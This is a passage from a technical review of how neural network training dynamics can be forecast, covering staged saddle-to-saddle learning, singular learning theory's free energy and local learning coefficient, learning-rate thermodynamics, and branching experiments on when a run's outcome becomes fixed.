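Here η is the learning rate, and κ is usually the number of weights that multiply together in the neuron's output. If the neuron's initial weights have size r, the threshold c is ln(1/r) for κ = 2 and 1/r − 1 for κ = 3. Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed delay when κ = 2 but makes the wait about ten times longer when κ = 3.

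After a neuron activates, the algorithm trains all the active neurons together until the loss stops falling. It then recalculates the remaining error and returns to the dormant neurons. This produces a list of jump times and the loss levels between them.

Kunin and colleagues applied the algorithm to four kinds of network. For the diagonal networks of Pesme and Flammarion, they proved that it gives the correct sequence of jumps as the initial weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, they conjectured formulas that do not require whitened inputs, and these predicted well how the modes grew in simulations. They also studied a linear transformer that learns to do regression from examples in its input. This network first learns the directions in which the inputs vary most. Its formula gives only the earliest possible time of each jump, but running the algorithm numerically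 reproduced the training curves closely.

The remaining case was modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in a network with quadratic neurons. On a clock with 20 hours, for example, 15 + 8 = 3. Kunin and colleagues represented each number by a shifted copy of one template, built from three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Their theory predicts that the network learns the strongest wave first and that the loss on each plateau is the sum of the squared strengths of the waves not yet learned, divided by 20. The loss should therefore step down from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero. The network learned the waves in this order, and the algorithm, started from the same initial weights, closely matched their growth. The network trained on every possible pair of numbers, so the result is not a forecast of grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data.

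*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) has since applied the method to longer chains of such operations. In all these cases, the forecaster has to know the statistical structure of the data, and also needs the initial weights to predict the exact timing. Kunin and colleagues have no general proof that the algorithm matches gradient flow, and they say its main limitation is that it is restricted to two-layer networks.

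### Targets that depend on a few directions

Other results concern inputs with a large number d of components and a target that depends on only one direction in the input (a single-index model) or a few (a multi-index model). *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (2024) points out that a network learning a single-index model can stall only at the saddle where it starts. A network learning a multi-index model may reach further saddles. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes how training first finds the directions that carry the simplest parts of the target, then those that carry more complex parts.

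Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measure the difficulty of such a target by its leap, roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network has to discover at once. If every input is 1 or −1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new input. The target x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because the network must discover all three inputs together. They conjecture that the computation needed grows as d^max(leap, 2), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling d would then multiply it by four for the first target and by eight for the second. They contrast the leap with an older measure, the information exponent, which describes only the start of training.

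They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a specially adapted training procedure. Bietti, Bruna and Pillaud-Vivien (2023), in *On Learning Gaussian Multi-index Models with Gradient Flow*, found that the largest leap also controls how long gradient flow takes in a model that fits the nonlinear part of the target much faster than it finds the directions. A forecaster can use these results to predict how the waiting time grows with d, but not at which update the loss will drop. Calculating the leap also requires knowing the target function, which is usually what the network is being trained to learn.

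### What survives in ordinary training

Most of the assumptions behind the exact solution do not hold in ordinary training. The inputs are correlated, the initial weights are random and often not very small, the steps are finite and noisy, and the network is nonlinear. The order of learning stays the same under several of these changes. Simon and colleagues cite many experiments in which nonlinear networks learn simpler functions before more complex ones. They also report that minibatch noise, greater depth and penalties on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time. The exact timing is less robust, because it depends on the size of the initial weights and, in some architectures, on which neuron happens to start ahead.

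The order also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, rescales each update so that all its modes have about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon makes every mode of a linear network grow at the same speed. Each mode then takes a time proportional to √s to learn, so the mode with s = 4 takes twice as long as the mode with s = 1, whereas gradient descent learns the mode with s = 4 first.

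Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a nonlinear image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits, each with an added pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. The network began using the pixel early when trained with Muon, but relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer when trained with gradient descent. The advantage of gradient descent disappeared when they made the pixel bright enough to become the stronger feature.

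Most loss curves for large models look smooth, but Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve could be the sum of many small drops. In the two-matrix formula, if the modes have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the time needed to learn each one grows roughly in proportion to its position in the list. By time t, the network has learned a number of modes roughly proportional to t, and the loss from the rest falls approximately as 1/t. The total loss then looks like a smooth power law even though every mode has its own S-shaped curve. This shows that learning in stages can produce a smooth loss curve, but not that language models learn this way.

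*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports plateaus and drops in a small nonlinear network. It proposes a different explanation for them, based on free energy, which weighs a solution's fit against its complexity.

### Progress during a plateau

In the two-mode example, the weaker mode grows from 0.0073 to 0.0197 between τ and 1.5τ, while the loss looks settled near 0.49. Growth by a factor of e over this interval implies s = 1 under the growth equation. With 0.0197 as the new initial strength, the mode should reach half strength after another 1.95τ, or 3.45τ from the start, which is exactly when it does. A forecaster who knows which pattern to measure can therefore use two checkpoints to predict the next drop in the loss before it is visible.

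Nonlinear networks can also make progress that the loss doesn't show. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on a target that depended on two directions in the input. Kumar then scored how closely the directions that most affected the network's output aligned with those two, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. Over 50 random starts, the average score rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates, while the loss stayed near its initial value of 1. Kumar also froze the hidden features at different points in training and fitted a new output layer to them. The error with the new layer fell from 0.829 to 0.455 over the same 200 updates, so the features had become much more useful before the network's own output improved.

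Kumar proved that, for a different family of targets, this kind of progress occurs on a plateau and the loss later falls. The proof assumes unlimited Gaussian data and very small initial weights, and it gives no practical estimate of when the loss will fall. Refitting the output layer is still a promising test for forecasters, because they can do it on a checkpoint without knowing the true directions.

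Accuracy can also change during a plateau. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) analyses linear networks that act as classifiers, where the answer is the class with the highest score. When all the scores are close to zero, tiny changes in them can alter which one is highest, and so change many answers, while barely changing the squared error.

Some plateaus are permanent. Bietti and colleagues found targets for which one version of gradient flow, which trains only the directions and keeps the nonlinear function fixed, ends up in a poor local minimum with high probability. The loss is flat there, as it is on a temporary plateau, so we can't tell from the loss curve alone whether the loss will drop again.

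## Free-energy accounts and how they have been tested

In physics, the free energy of a state combines its energy with the number of ways it can occur. A high-energy state can still be the most likely one if it can occur in many more ways than the others. Researchers apply this idea to neural networks by treating the loss as the energy and the volume of good weights as the number of ways. They use the term "free energy" in two senses. In singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, the amount of data determines the balance between loss and volume. In thermodynamic accounts of training, the noise in gradient descent determines this balance, and the learning rate acts as a temperature.

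### The free energy formula

Bayesian inference gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior φ(w), the probability of weights w before any data. After n examples, the probability of w is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)), a distribution known as the posterior. The loss L(w) here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. The free energy of a region of weight space adds up these unnormalized probabilities and takes minus the logarithm:

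F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

A low free energy means a high probability. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 5, it is about 150 times as probable. For large n, Watanabe derived the approximation

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is the local learning coefficient of the point that reaches it. (This λ has nothing to do with the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel.) The approximation leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior.

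The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the best value shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. For example, if the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights within tolerance form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is w₁² and w₂ makes no difference, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe λ as the number of bits of extra precision needed to halve the excess loss.

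In a classical statistical model with d weights and a single best setting, λ is d/2. Neural networks can have a much smaller λ because many changes to their weights do not change the outputs. λ also differs between solutions in the same network, which makes it useful as a measure of a solution's complexity.

Suppose a network has a simple solution with a high loss and a complex solution with a low loss. The term nL grows in proportion to the data, while λ log n grows more and more slowly. With little data, the simple solution can therefore have the lower free energy, but with enough data the complex one always does. If the complex solution has a loss lower by ΔL and a coefficient higher by Δλ, they change places when

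n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

### The crossing in the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues tested this formula in the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that stores six features in two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one feature is active at a time. The weights assign each feature an arrow in a plane, and at many of the points where the gradient is zero, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A 5-gon stores five features and leaves out the sixth, while a 6-gon stores all six with more interference between neighbours.

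The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, while the 6-gon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The 5-gon has a lower λ because the two coordinates of its unused arrow, and that arrow's bias, can vary without affecting the loss. In the 6-gon, these three numbers are fixed, and each adds ½ to λ.

The loss differs by 0.02055 and λ by 1.5, so n / log n has to reach 73, which happens at about n = 445:

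| Examples | Free energy of the 5-gon | Free energy of the 6-gon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

This calculation drops the constants. Chen and colleagues used a prior that makes large weights less likely, and the 6-gon has larger weights, which adds about 2.75 to its free energy relative to the 5-gon. Including this difference moves the crossing to n = 601. When they sampled from the posterior, the samples shifted from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

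The agreement between the predicted and observed crossings depends on whether the loss is the squared error or half of it. Chen and colleagues define the probability of an input x as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), where f(x) is the reconstruction, so the formula should use half the squared error. Their published losses use the full squared error, as can be seen from the 5-gon's loss of 0.069, of which the ignored feature alone contributes 1/18, or 0.056. Halving both losses moves the predicted crossing to about 1,010 without the prior and 1,317 with it, roughly twice the observed value. The match at 601 therefore holds only if the sampling also used the full squared error. Either way, the formula correctly predicts which solution takes over as the amount of data grows.

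### Opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues then trained the same model with minibatch gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. They started most of the illustrated runs near a 4-gon to make transitions easier to see. The loss settled on plateaus that matched known polygons and dropped suddenly between them.

They estimated λ at regular intervals. The method moves the weights randomly around the current point, while pulling them back toward it, and measures how much the loss rises on average. A large rise means that few nearby settings of the weights are as good, so λ is high. The estimate stepped up whenever the loss stepped down. For some of the simplest polygons the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true λ, but their order still made sense.

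These results led Chen and colleagues to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also shifts from the first to the second at some amount of data. If the constants are ignored, this rules out a transition in which the loss and λ both fall, because the new solution would have the lower free energy at every amount of data. If transitions also occur in the same order in both training and the posterior, each one should reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before. Of the eight kinds of transition they saw in training, six appeared to have a Bayesian counterpart. The other two would occur in the posterior at such small n that the free-energy formula is unreliable.

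The hypothesis does not predict whether training will make every transition that the posterior makes. No training run moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although Chen and colleagues had confirmed this transition by sampling. Some runs moved instead to a variant of the 5-gon that always outputs the average value of the ignored feature. This variant has a λ of 8.5, the same as the 6-gon, but a higher loss of 0.0618. With the prior included, the 6-gon has the lower free energy from about 200 examples onward, or about 400 if the losses are halved, and these networks had 1,000 examples. A forecaster who knew every loss and λ and expected training to move to the lowest free energy would have predicted the wrong next step.

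### A general solution that later disappears

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to explain a puzzle in larger networks. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 examples. Each example paired eight numbers with a noisy weighted sum of them. The hidden weighting, or task, stayed the same within a sequence, and the transformer had to infer it from the earlier examples. Each sequence's task came from a fixed set of M tasks.

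A transformer can do this in a general or a specialized way. The general way is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the task from the examples alone and works equally well on new tasks. The specialized way is to memorize the M training tasks and average them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. This gives the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks but works badly on others.

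For intermediate values of M, the transformers first came to behave like ridge regression and then moved toward the specialized method. Their loss on new tasks fell and later rose again. If ridge regression has the lower λ, free energy can explain both why this less accurate method came first and why the transformers later moved away from it. A preference for accuracy would not explain the first change, nor would a preference for simplicity explain the second. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ, and their results supported the free-energy account.

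The formula also suggests that the crossing should come later as the number of tasks, M, grows, because the specialized method's advantage in loss shrinks toward zero. In the experiments, training paths bent more strongly toward ridge regression as M increased, up to the point where the transformers no longer specialized. This evidence is only partly predictive, because Panwar and colleagues had already observed the temporary ridge solution in 2024, and the new test was the estimates of λ.

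In grokking, a network moves in the opposite direction, from memorizing to generalizing. The formula allows both directions because either kind of solution can be the simpler one. A forecaster therefore has to know λ for both solutions before predicting which will come first.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and learns from rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the formula to this setting:

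F ≈ nG + λ log n

Here n is the number of episodes of experience, and the regret G is the gap between the best achievable average reward and the network's average reward. The proof defines a version of the posterior in which weights with lower regret are more probable. It also requires that no episode can earn more than the best average reward achievable from its starting position. This condition holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal strategy, but it fails in many games of chance.

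They tested the idea on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse typically began by moving up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner efficiently, picking up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. In 25 runs with the cheese scattered in 60% of episodes, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell sharply.

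Other researchers had seen stages in reinforcement learning before, but Elliott and colleagues had predicted both the stages and the rise in λ from the theory. They also warn that if training stops in the second stage, the mouse looks competent whenever the cheese is in the corner but is not really looking for cheese. According to the formula, a flawed but simple strategy can have the lower free energy if its λ is lower by more than its extra regret times n / log n.

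### Complexity that falls while the loss stays flat

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy. One proponent of singular learning theory says this led to a prediction in mid-2023 that training should include stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while λ falls. Researchers later found one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression. The proponent says the researchers only partly understood what was changing in the regression models.

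The mouse experiments show the same pattern. During the final stage, λ gradually fell in every run while the strategy and the regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a shift to a simpler representation of the same behaviour.

These observations are more informative than another pair of opposing staircases, because they can't be seen in a loss curve. But the prediction did not specify when the fall would start or how large it would be, and someone monitoring a run would have to keep estimating λ to notice it.

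### Can free energy predict the waiting time?

In chemistry, the Arrhenius equation implies that the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the energy barrier the molecules have to cross. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether something similar holds for neural networks, with the change in free energy in place of the barrier.

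Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs as training data. Grokking occurred in 168 of them. For each of these, Lakkapragada compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the time between memorizing the training pairs and generalizing to the rest. The fitted line had the expected slope, but the points were widely scattered around it, so free energy explained little of the variation. The sign of the slope is also weak support, because Lakkapragada describes the free energy as falling during the transition but gives the change a sign that would mean it rose.

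A second test used 60 copies of the toy model of superposition. The line sloped upward with one method of detecting transitions and downward with another, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

A weak relationship is not surprising, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the energy barrier rather than the energy difference between the start and the end. Lakkapragada leaves the measurement of free-energy barriers to future work. Leaving out the 332 networks that never generalized also removed the longest waits. Estimates of λ add further error. In linear networks, where theory gives the value of λ, Lakkapragada's estimates followed the shape of the theoretical curve but were roughly 13% too low.

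Calculating the change in free energy requires the network from after the transition, so even a close fit would not have been a forecast. Other measurements that might predict grokking can be taken before the transition.

Elliott and colleagues did find a good way to predict timing, but it doesn't use free energy. Their networks discounted future rewards by a factor γ for each move, which gives an effective planning horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) moves. If α is the share of episodes with scattered cheese, the move from the first stage to the second came after approximately

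−180 + 688α + 15.1h

updates. With α = 0.5, raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon from 50 to 100 moves and delays the predicted transition from update 919 to update 1,674. The equation explained 99.3% of the variation and was never off by more than 9.1%. Elliott and colleagues fitted it to finished runs, though, so its accuracy on new settings could be lower.

The equation also doesn't fit the theory well. Elliott and colleagues note that scattering the cheese more often gives the mouse a stronger incentive to leave the first stage. A larger gap in regret should make the crossing happen earlier, but in the fitted equation the transition happens later as α increases. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because α could also affect the gap in λ.

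### Susceptibilities and patterning

Wang and Murfet use the posterior to make a different kind of forecast: how a change in the training data would change what a network learns. They start with an observable φ, meaning any number that can be calculated from the weights, such as the loss on a particular test. A susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes as one training example gets more weight. They estimate it without retraining, from the formula

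χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on that example, L is the average loss, and the covariance is taken over weights sampled near a trained network.

Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, both equally likely. The first has a loss of 1 on the example and φ = 3, and the second has a loss of 2 and φ = 5. The covariance is 0.5, so the susceptibility is −0.5. Increasing the example's weight by 0.1 multiplies the two probabilities by exp(−0.1) and exp(−0.2) before normalization, which makes the first setting slightly more likely. The average of φ falls from 4 to 3.95, matching the predicted change of −0.5 × 0.1.

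With many observables and many examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ, and a small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the averages of the observables by dμ = χ dh. In patterning, a researcher works backwards, choosing dμ and solving for the smallest reweighting dh that should produce it.

In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. They gave zero, normal, double or quadruple weight to the tokens that the method picked out, and trained four models at each setting. With zero weight, the circuit almost never formed. With double or quadruple weight, it formed earlier, and the models with quadruple weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This is a modest test of the theory,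 since many of the chosen tokens were in repeated phrases, which are an obvious place to look for tokens that affect this circuit.

The result of their second experiment was harder to anticipate. They trained transformers to classify sequences of parentheses as properly nested or not. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are badly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Networks trained on the original data classified an average of 31% of the omitted sequences correctly, and most of these networks had learned to compare the counts.

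Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise λ for one solution more than for the other. Adding sequences that were almost properly nested raised λ for the nesting solution, as intended. All 100 networks trained on this data learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted sequences fell to 0.4%. They then added sequences with almost equal counts, to raise λ for the counting solution. Accuracy rose to 50%, as they had hoped, but the cause was a fall in λ for both solutions that was much larger for nesting. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes very small ones.

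Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that developers can use the scores to train another language model, and it often gives higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. The team reweighted its training pairs with the aim of lowering the loss on comparisons where style points to the worse answer, even if the loss rose where style points to the better one. These are the average accuracies over five seeds:

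| Test | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Style points to the worse answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Style points to the better answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The reweighting had the intended effect, but it mostly improved one kind of accuracy at the expense of another. The first three rows come from the benchmark whose losses defined the target, so the result on RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell slightly, is the more independent check. With a more detailed target, the gain in the first row was 10.2 points, overall accuracy on the first benchmark rose 1.7 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell 4.3 points.

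The weights calculated from this model also reduced the bias of related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and had a partial effect on a model from a different family. A susceptibility can only be measured on a network that is already trained, but if the weights transfer between models, a developer could measure a small model and use the results to forecast how a change in the data would affect a larger one.

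### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

The main objection to these accounts is that gradient descent does not sample the Bayesian posterior. The posterior distributes probability over all regions of weight space, however far apart they are. Gradient descent takes small steps from its current position, so it may never reach a region with lower free energy if a barrier blocks the path. Chen and colleagues accept that transitions in the posterior and transitions during training are not necessarily connected. They suggest that training may not move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon because that move is very unlikely at any given update.

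Noise doesn't solve this problem, even over a very long run. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) summarizes a result by Chaudhari and Soatto that, at a fixed learning rate, the weights settle into a distribution of the form exp(−Φ(w)/T). This resembles a posterior, but Φ equals the training loss only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, which is generally not true in neural networks.

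The formula also doesn't give the number of updates before a transition, because it contains the number of examples, n, but not the learning rate. Under gradient flow, doubling the learning rate halves the number of updates before each transition but doesn't move the crossing in the formula. In the toy model, the networks went through several stages while training on the same 1,000 examples, so n didn't change. Elliott and colleagues compare n to the number of episodes used so far, which is more natural when every update brings new data, but they say the exact relationship is still unknown.

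Opposing staircases are weak evidence on this point because other theories also predict them. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, for example, a network becomes more complex each time its loss drops, and the explanation doesn't involve a posterior.

Defenders of the approach reply that its predictions have often held anyway. Chen and colleagues argue that the same critical points shape both Bayesian learning and gradient descent, so they expect some correspondence between the two. Elliott and colleagues treat the posterior as a simplified model of training and test its predictions by experiment. Wang and Murfet explicitly assume that gradient descent finds solutions that the posterior makes likely. They cite earlier evidence for this assumption and argue that their own interventions support it.

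The interventions are the strongest of these replies because they could easily have failed. They support using local measurements around a trained network more than they support the idea that training always moves to the region with the lowest free energy. The formula can at best suggest the order in which known solutions will appear in a new run. Researchers could list the toy model's polygons in advance, but nobody has such a list of solutions for a language model.

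### The learning rate as a temperature

The thermodynamic account starts from gradient descent itself, so it includes the learning rate and a time scale. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, describe the loss as a valley with a river running along the bottom:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

Here y is the position along the river, x is the distance from it, c is the height of the riverbed and a is the sharpness of the valley. During training, the weights drift slowly down the river while gradient noise keeps pushing them from side to side.

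If the noise in each gradient has standard deviation σ, one update multiplies the variance of x by (1 − ηa)² and adds η²σ². When ηa is small, these effects balance at a variance of about ησ²/(2a). The sideways motion therefore adds

½a × ησ²/(2a) = ησ²/4

to the average loss. The sharpness cancels out, so every sideways direction with the same noise adds the same amount. Physicists know a similar result as the equipartition theorem, in which each vibration in a warm object has the same average energy, proportional to the temperature. The learning rate takes the place of temperature here.

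This leads to a simple forecast: after a short decay in the learning rate, the final loss should be a straight-line function of the final rate. Liu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 10,000 updates with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and lowered the rate to a different final value η over the last 1,000 updates of each run. For the larger final values, the loss closely followed

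3.145 + 110η

Under a linear relationship between the loss and the final learning rate, lowering that rate from 0.0006 to 0.0003 reduces the loss by 0.033 nats. The relationship did not hold at very low rates, and the loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 rather than zero.

The model also explains this failure. After the learning rate drops to η, the excess loss from the sideways motion shrinks as exp(−2aηt), where t counts updates. With a = 10, this loss takes 50 updates to fall to 37% of its initial size if η = 0.001, and 500 if η = 0.0001. If the learning rate falls too quickly, the weights don't have time to settle. For valleys that are all equally sharp, Liu and colleagues calculated that the best schedule halves the rate when the decay starts, then lowers it in proportion to 1/(1 + t/t₀), where t₀ = 2/(aη) and η is the rate before the decay. Simulations of the simplified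 loss confirmed this.

As in Schmid and Murray's equations, noise also pushes the weights away from sharply curved regions, so a valley that narrows downstream slows the drift along the river. On average, the weights follow the slope of a free energy:

F(y) = c(y) + (ησ²/4) log a(y)

This has the form of free energy in physics, energy minus temperature times entropy, with a temperature of ησ²/2 and an entropy of −½ log a. In the same valley, the Bayesian posterior has a temperature of 1/n. The two accounts look similar because both involve a temperature, but they predict changes in response to different things, since more data lowers the posterior's temperature and a lower learning rate lowers that of gradient descent.

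Liu and colleagues looked for this push by training GPT-2 at peak learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, ending every run at 0.0006. They compared runs whose learning rates, summed over all updates, gave the same total. Without the push, these runs should have had the same loss. Their losses were nearly the same, though slightly lower at smaller rates, so the push appeared to be weak early in training. The final loss depended mainly on the total and on the final rate, both of which a developer knows from the schedule before the run starts.

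The slope and intercept still have to come from earlier runs. Liu and colleagues fitted them to a single small model over a short stretch of training. Their theory leaves out momentum and assumes that the river is straight. Temperature also may not always be proportional to the learning rate. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) treats the training loss as the energy and looks for the temperature at which trained networks minimize the free energy. This temperature rises with the learning rate, but not linearly.

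## Experiments on how early the outcome is fixed

Researchers can test how much of a run's outcome is settled at a given point by copying the partly trained network and training the copies further in slightly different ways. If the copies end up with the same weights, the differences in training did not matter. If their weights end up far apart, a forecaster could not have predicted the final weights at that point without knowing the exact details of the remaining training.

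### Branching a run

In a branching experiment, a researcher trains a network to time t, makes two copies and trains both to the end. The copies may receive the remaining data in different orders, or one of them may start with slightly altered weights. The researcher then computes the loss along the straight line between the final weights θ and θ′. The loss barrier is

B = max over α from 0 to 1 of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

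The last two terms give the loss at each point if it changed evenly from one network to the other. Suppose the two networks have final losses of 0.10 and 0.14, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.50. An even change would give 0.12 there, so the barrier is at least 1.38. If the barrier is close to zero, the copies are in the same loss basin, a relationship called linear mode connectivity.

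Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ran this experiment on image classifiers. They gave the copies different data orders and different random distortions of the images. They measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, and treated anything below 2 percentage points as zero. A small network for handwritten digits passed the test even when they copied it before any training. For the larger networks, copies made at the start were accurate, but a network on the line between them did no better than random guessing. Later copies reached the same basin:

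| Network | Images | Point after which copies share a basin |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 settled later and Inception-v3 did not settle at any point they tried.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the length of a full run, restarting the learning rate schedule each time, and found that the barriers hardly changed.

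Fort and colleagues found a similar transition within the first two or three epochs. They also counted how often the fully trained copies gave different answers on test images. Copies in the same basin disagreed less often the later they had separated, but they still disagreed on some images, so knowing the basin is not enough to predict every answer the network will give.

### Critical periods

Earlier evidence that the start of training matters came from experiments that damaged the training data. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) reported that a temporary defect in a network's inputs can impair the finished network, much as a sensory deficit early in an animal's life can have lasting effects. The harm depended on when the defect began and how long it lasted. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found much of the same behaviour in deep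 linear networks, so it does not require nonlinear units.

The harm may be easier to undo than these results suggest. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), restarting the learning rate schedule after the defect ended nearly closed the gap with a network trained on clean data throughout. It also eliminated the related harm from training on a small part of the data first. Without a restart, the learning rate may be too low for the network to recover once the data improve. A forecast based on early damage therefore depends on the learning rate schedule for the rest of the run.

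### The effect of one changed weight

When the copies receive different data at every update, a researcher can't tell whether the network is fragile or the noise is simply strong. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues separated these explanations in *The Butterfly Effect*. They gave both copies the same minibatches, the same image distortions and fully deterministic arithmetic, and confirmed that undisturbed copies stayed identical to the end. They then disturbed one copy, once, at time t:

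θ′ₜ = θₜ + σε

Here ε is a random disturbance as large as the network's initial weights, so σ = 0.01 changes the weights by about 1% of their initialization scale. The direction of ε comes from either the gradient on an extra minibatch, which imitates a training step, or random noise distributed like the initial weights.

The main experiment used a ResNet-20 trained for 25,000 updates on CIFAR-10. Disturbing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier between the finished copies. Smaller disturbances changed only some of the weights, and changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier.

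The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when applied after 0.5% of the run, or 125 updates, while the learning rate was still warming up. After half the run, only disturbances of about 10% of the initialization scale produced a barrier. Disturbances at the start produced high barriers whether they followed a gradient or random noise, though direction mattered more later in training. Because everything else was identical, Kwok and colleagues could attribute the early instability mainly to the state of the network, rather than to continuing noise or the particular direction of the disturbance.

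Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, used disturbances of size 10⁻⁷ and varied when they disturbed the network and when they compared the copies. With VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only if they disturbed the network before about update 2,500 and compared the copies after that point. A comparison at update 2,000 would therefore have made a disturbance at the start wrongly appear harmless.

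For ResNet-20, the turning point came between updates 100 and 500, about when the neural tangent kernel stopped changing rapidly. The kernel kept changing after that, but within a narrow range that Zhou and colleagues call a cone. These later changes were still useful, since the network generally did better the later it was switched to linearized training, as in Fort and colleagues' experiments.

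The three studies of ResNet-20 place the transition at update 2,000, at updates 100–500 and at about update 125. Differences in network details and training settings may explain part of the gap, but the studies also disturbed training in different ways. Different data orders keep pushing the copies apart, while a single small change has to grow by itself. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that a single change produces lower barriers than continuing noise. The outcome therefore becomes fixed gradually, as the network becomes able to withstand larger and larger disturbances.

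### How quickly the copies separate

In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small initial distance δ between two copies grows to roughly δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.01 per training update, a distance of 10⁻⁷ grows to 1 in about 1,612 updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 230 updates.

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over the run, and that the curves for different sizes of disturbance were almost indistinguishable. Within the range they tested, knowing the initial weights more precisely would help a forecaster even less than in a system where disturbances grow exponentially.

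*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) did find a phase of exponential separation in small networks, where the Lyapunov exponent became positive as the learning rate rose. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because a phase of exponential growth in a small network does not imply exponential growth throughout the training of a larger one. In these small networks, training was fastest near the learning rate at which almost every starting point became sensitive, as *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) also describes. Choosing a learning rate low enough to avoid this sensitivity could therefore slow training.

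### Settings, pretraining and scale

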